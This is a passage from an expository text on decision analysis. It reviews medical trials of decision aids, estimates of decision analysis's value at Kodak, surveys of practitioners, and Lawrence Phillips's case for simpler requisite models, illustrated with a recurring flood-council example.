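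The decision analysis took up to an hour at a computer. Patients answered standard gambles about the possible outcomes, such as side effects or a disabling stroke. The software combined their answers with an estimate of their risk of heart disease and stroke, and printed a sheet showing whether taking or declining the drugs had the higher expected utility. Of the 103 patients assigned to this interview, three could not finish it and two refused. Those who finished may not all have understood the questions.

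The main outcome was the patient's score on the Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire that asks how uncertain, uninformed and unsupported people feel about a choice and how clear they are about what matters to them. The researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 100, where a lower score means less conflict. They also tested what patients knew about high blood pressure:

| Group | Decisional conflict | Correct answers |
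|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 44.2 | 60% |
| Video and leaflets | 33.3 | 75% |
| Decision analysis | 28.2 | 71% |
| Both | 27.1 | 75% |

Decision analysis reduced patients' conflict about their decisions more than the video did, but adding the video to the analysis made hardly any difference. Montgomery and colleagues estimated that the analysis lowered conflict scores by an average of 9.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.8 to 13.0), after adjusting for patients' scores at the start. Most of the improvement came from patients feeling better informed and clearer about their values. There was no evidence that they thought they had made a better decision.

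Some of the benefit may have come from the attention, because patients in the analysis groups spent up to an hour with a researcher and the others did not. The researcher avoided discussing the patients' worries about the drugs, but being asked questions in a friendly way might still make people feel better supported.

The analysis did not noticeably change what patients did. Three months later, 68 per cent of those who had a decision analysis were on the drugs, compared with 66 per cent of the others. Patients' treatment matched their own printed recommendations no better than chance. Kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.06. Patients went back to their own doctors after the interview, and the researchers thought the doctors' views had probably influenced the decision.

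The trial therefore cannot show whether following an analysis makes patients healthier, since they generally did not follow it. The researchers tested whether the interview helped people decide, and did not collect blood pressure readings.

In a commentary printed with the paper, Jack Dowie of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine called it "highly questionable" that less conflict is always good. The flood councillors, for example, might reasonably feel less certain after an analysis showed that two plans were almost equally good, while a confident but mistaken analyst could make them feel much better. Dowie also objected to comparing decision analysis with a perfect method, since the real alternative is a doctor's unaided judgement, which has plenty of faults too. He thought that patients who prefer an explicit calculation should have a right to one, whatever the average patient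 scores on a questionnaire. A trial cannot settle whether patients have that right.

### Birth after a caesarean

Women who have had one caesarean can plan another or try for a vaginal birth, which may end in an emergency caesarean. Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues randomly assigned 742 pregnant women in England and Scotland to usual care, an information programme or a decision analysis (*Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean*, 2007). The information programme and the decision analysis both ran on a laptop.

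| Group | Change in decisional conflict compared with usual care | Vaginal births |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | | 30% |
| Information programme | −6.2 | 29% |
| Decision analysis | −4.0 | 37% |

The 29 per cent figure comes from HEXI's *Making decisions about birth after caesarean*, a website that also presents interviews with women from the trial. While the trial was still recruiting, Montgomery (2004) noted in *The DiAMOND trial protocol* that differences of about 5 to 7.5 points on the conflict scale separate people who make a decision from those who put it off. The information programme reached that range, but the decision analysis did not.

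This may be because the decision analysis gave women less information. The information programme gave the probability of each outcome in numbers and pictures. In the decision analysis, women read descriptions of the outcomes, but the probabilities were in a decision tree they could not see. They received a recommendation without the figures they needed to question it.

The researchers suggested that decision analysis might substantially affect national caesarean rates. The evidence for this is weak, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.94 to 2.14, includes 1, meaning no effect. Even a real increase in vaginal births would be an improvement only for women who wanted a vaginal birth, and the protocol explicitly avoided promoting either kind of birth.

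The researchers also simplified step three by replacing standard gambles with a visual analogue scale, a line on which women marked where each outcome fell between the worst and the best. This is much easier, but it doesn't capture their attitude to risk. Suppose a woman rates a vaginal birth at 1, an emergency caesarean at 0 and a planned caesarean at 0.7, and an attempt at vaginal birth has a 0.75 chance of success. The programme recommends the attempt, because 0.75 is higher than 0.7. But in a standard gamble, she might give up a planned caesarean only if the chance of a vaginal birth were at least 0.8. Her utility for the planned caesarean would then be 0.8, which is higher than 0.75, so it would be the better choice for her.

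### Atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots and strokes. Warfarin prevents more of these strokes than aspirin does, but it increases the risk of bleeding and requires regular blood tests. Researchers in Newcastle planned a trial with three groups:

- in the *explicit* group, patients saw their own risks and answered standard gambles, and a computer used the answers in a decision analysis;
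- in the *implicit* group, patients saw their own risks and discussed them with the doctor, without any gambles;
- in the *guidelines* group, the doctor gave advice from paper guidelines based on the same decision analysis.

The researchers dropped the explicit group in October 2003, according to the trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II* (2002). Kaner, Heaven and colleagues (2007), in *Medical communication and technology*, filmed 29 of the first 31 consultations. The patients, whose median age was 72, had difficulty understanding the standard gamble. In the eight explicit consultations, the gambles took up between 28 and 51 per cent of the time. These consultations had a median length of 44 minutes, compared with 31 for the implicit tool and 21 for the guidelines. An ordinary appointment with a British family doctor lasts about ten minutes.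 The doctors did not get faster with practice.

Thomson, Eccles and colleagues (2007), in *A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment*, reported results for the other two groups, 109 patients in all. Decisional conflict immediately after the consultation was 0.18 lower with the computer tool. If the researchers used the questionnaire's original scale from 1 to 5, that difference is about 4.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

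The effect on treatment was much larger. Among patients who were not already taking warfarin, 15 of the 16 in the guidelines group started it, compared with 4 of the 16 who used the computer tool. Thomson and colleagues pointed out that the tool had reduced the use of an effective treatment, which might harm patients' health.

Whether these twelve or so patients were worse off depends on how much they minded bleeding and blood tests compared with a stroke. The guidelines must have contained some assumption about this, presumably an average of other people's preferences. Patients who disliked the treatment more than average could have been right to refuse it. Others may have refused because the risk looked small on the screen. The explicit group could have helped separate these explanations, because it would have shown which treatment each patient's own utilities favoured. Each group also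 had a single doctor, so the difference could partly reflect how persuasive each doctor was.

The three trials therefore do not fairly test the full procedure. Patients with high blood pressure completed standard gambles, but their treatment was unrelated to the result. The women in the caesarean trial may have acted on their analyses, but their utilities came from ratings. In the atrial fibrillation trial, where treatment changed most, the published comparison did not include patients' utilities.

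### The value of decision analysis at Kodak

In a 2001 paper, Robert Clemen and Robert Kwit estimated that decision analysis had contributed about a billion dollars to Eastman Kodak. They used records of 178 projects that the company's analysts had worked on between 1990 and 1999.

An estimate of this kind starts from the difference in *expected net present value*, the average profit after discounting future money, between the best alternative in an analysis and a baseline. The obvious baseline is what the company would have done without the analysis. In the version of the flood example that puts a price on flooded homes, the average loss is 30 million dollars if the town does nothing and 26 million if it builds the levee. An analyst who assumes that the council would otherwise have done nothing can claim a gain of 4 million dollars. If the council would have built the levee anyway, the town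 paid for the analysis and gained nothing from it.

The other problem is that both sides of the gap come from the analysts' forecasts. The optimizer's curse makes the forecast for the winning alternative too high on average, so the gap will usually be too large. Suppose the company chose among three alternatives with the same true value in each of the 178 projects, and each forecast had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 million dollars. The best forecast would beat the baseline by an average of 8.5 million. The records would show a total gain from decision analysis of about 1.5 billion dollars, although the true gain was zero.

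Kodak's alternatives surely differed in value, so some of the billion dollars is probably real. Comparing the forecasts with what the projects eventually earned would give a better estimate. The comparison would reveal only the profits of the alternatives Kodak chose, but it would show how much the analysts overestimated them. It would still miss some benefits, such as managers understanding a business better or dropping a bad idea before anyone estimates its cost.

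Other published figures have the same weakness. *Summary of Decision Analysis Applications in the Operations Research Literature, 1990−2001* (Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner, 2002) reports estimated long-term benefits of tens of billions of dollars for the Gas Research Institute, which used a scoring method to plan its research every year. A system for managing oil and gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico supposedly added hundreds of millions of dollars. The people who had built or used these systems made the estimates.

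### Effects on groups

In a 2007 paper, *How Effective Are Decision Analyses?*, Schilling, Oeser and Schaub examined the effects on the people who take part. They looked at whether the decision process improves and whether the members of the group become more closely aligned. Alignment matters because a group that cannot agree may never carry out the best plan. Researchers can measure both effects soon after a meeting, without waiting years to see how a plan turns out.

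An analyst could measure alignment in the flood council by asking every member to score the three plans before and after the analysis. If the scores moved closer together, the members would have become more aligned, but two days of ordinary discussion or the mayor announcing a favourite could have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of the analysis, researchers would need to compare the council with a similar group that spent the same time on the problem without it.

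A group can also agree on a mistake. For example, if it has left wetland out of its analysis, its members will not disagree about wetland. Agreement is most useful as a measure when the group's main problem is that it cannot act, and least useful when everybody already shares the same wrong belief. Participants' reports that the process went well are open to the same doubt as low decisional conflict, because people tend to approve of a process that supported what they wanted.

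### Which steps practitioners carry out

James Corner and Craig Kirkwood surveyed applications of decision analysis published between 1970 and 1989 to find out how analysts work in practice. They and Donald Keefer covered 1990 to 2001 in a second survey, published in 2004. Its supporting report, by Keefer and colleagues, summarises 86 applications from 16 journals, 40 of them from *Interfaces*, a journal about management science in practice.

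The largest detailed group in the report concerns energy, with 26 applications. Sorting their summaries by the kind of preference model they mention gives this result:

| Preference model in the summary | Applications |
|---|---|
| A utility function | 7 |
| A value function or score over several attributes, without a utility function | 8 |
| Neither | 11 |

Only two of the seven summaries in the top row clearly describe both a utility function over several attributes and uncertainty about the consequences, as Keeney's four steps require. One is about operating hydroelectric reservoirs at Lake Kariba in Africa, and the other is about a simulated nuclear accident. Two more combine probability trees with a utility function over a single measure. A one-paragraph summary can easily leave out a step, so the true number is probably higher, but the full procedure was clearly not the norm.

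Analysts put a great deal of work into uncertainty and much less into preferences, so a lack of time does not explain why they skipped steps. For a study of reactor safety, a team led by Keeney and von Winterfeldt collected about 1,000 probability distributions from some 40 experts. The New York Power Authority's analysts built a decision tree with more than 200 million paths to schedule the refuelling of a nuclear plant. At Oglethorpe Power in Georgia, analysts worked through trees with nearly 8,000 paths in two weeks. The lighter work on preferences fits Keeney's complaint in 1975 that the third step, utility, was the weakest in practice.

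Many of them compared only *expected money value*, the average amount of money each alternative would bring in, which assumes that the decision maker is risk neutral. Howard defended this shortcut in 1988, writing that attitude to risk was a practical concern in only 5 to 10 per cent of business decision analyses. The flood council's risk premiums support him for small stakes, because a premium grows with the square of the stake. A large company rarely risks enough on one project for the difference to matter, but a small town building a levee may well do so.

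Surveys of journals can mislead because they cover only published work. An analyst who draws a simple decision tree for a client has nothing new to publish, so ordinary practice probably uses fewer of the steps than the surveys suggest. The surveys also miss most of the studies that clients ignored, so the energy summaries in which management accepted the recommendation are poor evidence of how often managers do so.

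### Phillips's case for requisite models

Lawrence Phillips of the London School of Economics thinks it is often right to leave things out of a model. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025), he argues for a *requisite* model, one that is sufficient in form and content to resolve the problem. The analyst stops adding to the model when further work gives the participants no new ideas, or when the decision maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do.

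He usually builds such models in a *decision conference*, a meeting of a few days in which the people responsible for a decision work on a model together. An impartial facilitator runs the software and asks questions but never tells the group what to choose. Phillips credits the format to Cameron Peterson, a consultant in Washington. When about 20 managers from an elevator company turned up instead of the few he had expected, Peterson worked with all of them for three days.

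Phillips's first published case shows how a group can reach a decision without agreeing on the inputs. A British manufacturer's best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The managing director wanted a safer design, but the board had repeatedly refused over 11 months. Phillips and the managers drew a decision tree, which gave the new design an average value of £81.6 million and the old one £77.2 million. At a board meeting, three directors each disputed some of the figures. The old design had the higher value only with all their changes combined, and no director believed all of them, so the board approved the new design at that meeting.

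A British government committee on radioactive waste started with even more disagreement. Experts scored nine options on 26 criteria, and members of the public and other groups weighted the criteria. Deep burial ranked first under every group's weights, and all nine committee members accepted it, including Pete Wilkinson, a former chair of Greenpeace UK who had said he would never agree to it. He later told Phillips that he had accepted it because he thought the alternatives were even worse. The government adopted the recommendation in 2006 but had not chosen a site by 2025.

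Five of the cases in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* rank or compare options by something simpler than expected utility:

| Decision | What the model compares |
|---|---|
| Whether to redesign a product | Average money value |
| When to approve a flu vaccine | Average number of deaths and serious illnesses |
| How to manage radioactive waste | Weighted scores |
| Which drugs to develop | Weighted scores times the chance of approval, divided by cost |
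| What to offer a trade union | Weighted scores for each side |

Phillips considers it a simplification to replace utility with "preference value", a score for how good a consequence is, and to represent risk through probabilities, separate risk criteria or both.

### What a simpler model gives up

Defenders of the full procedure reply that the axioms guarantee a ranking that matches the council's preferences only if the utilities come from choices between lotteries. If the analyst replaces those choices with scores, the total is no longer the chance of getting the best consequence, and the axioms do not imply that the council should maximise it.

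Treating risk as a criterion can rank the options wrongly. Suppose the flood analyst scores each plan from 0 to 100 on cost and on the chance that the homes flood, with equal weights. The levee costs 20 million dollars, which scores 60. It cuts the chance of flooding from 0.5 to 0.1, which scores 80 on a linear scale, so its average is 70. Doing nothing and the buyout each average 50. But a councillor who hates leaving any risk might give a 0.1 chance only 30 points. The levee's average then falls to 45, and the town's best plan comes last. Scoring a 0.1 chance at 30 is inconsistent with expected utility, which requires each reduction of 0.1 in the probability to be worth the same.

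People can also draw wrong conclusions from a sound model if they read it informally. The managing director in Phillips's case saw from the product tree that the new design was worth 88.8 million pounds if its introduction went smoothly, which had a probability of 0.6. He asked whether he could justify spending up to 11.6 million, the difference between 88.8 million and the old product's 77.2 million, to ensure a smooth introduction. Phillips said yes. The correct limit is 7.2 million, because without the extra spending the company would still launch the new design, at an average value of 81.6 million. The director expected to need less than half of the 11.6 million, so the mistake probably cost nothing.

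Phillips has a strong reply to the defenders, which is that the guarantee is only as useful as the answers people give. The elderly patients in Newcastle used the theoretically correct method, but many of them could not follow the questions. An expected utility calculated from confused answers satisfies the axioms but represents nobody's preferences. A simple score that people understand may come closer to what they want. The flood council's analyst might also use the hours saved to find a missing objective, which could matter more than the exact shape of a utility curve.

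Phillips's rule for stopping is harder to accept because a decision maker's unease can disappear when three days of work have made everyone tired and committed, even if the model has not resolved the problem. He also expects people's attitudes to risk to shift as they hear persuasive arguments from others, a process psychologists have used to explain why groups often end up with more extreme views than their members started with. His evidence comes mainly from his own clients, and he judges the success of a model partly by their relief.

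A safer rule is to leave out a step only if no plausible answer would change the ranking. The flood council could skip the standard gamble on cost and use a straight line, which gives 20 million dollars a utility of 0.5 instead of 0.6. The levee would still rank first, with an expected utility of 0.735, against 0.65 for doing nothing and 0.60 for the buyout, and only a much lower answer to the gamble would change that. The council could not skip estimating the probability of a flood, because a low but plausible figure would make doing nothing the best plan.
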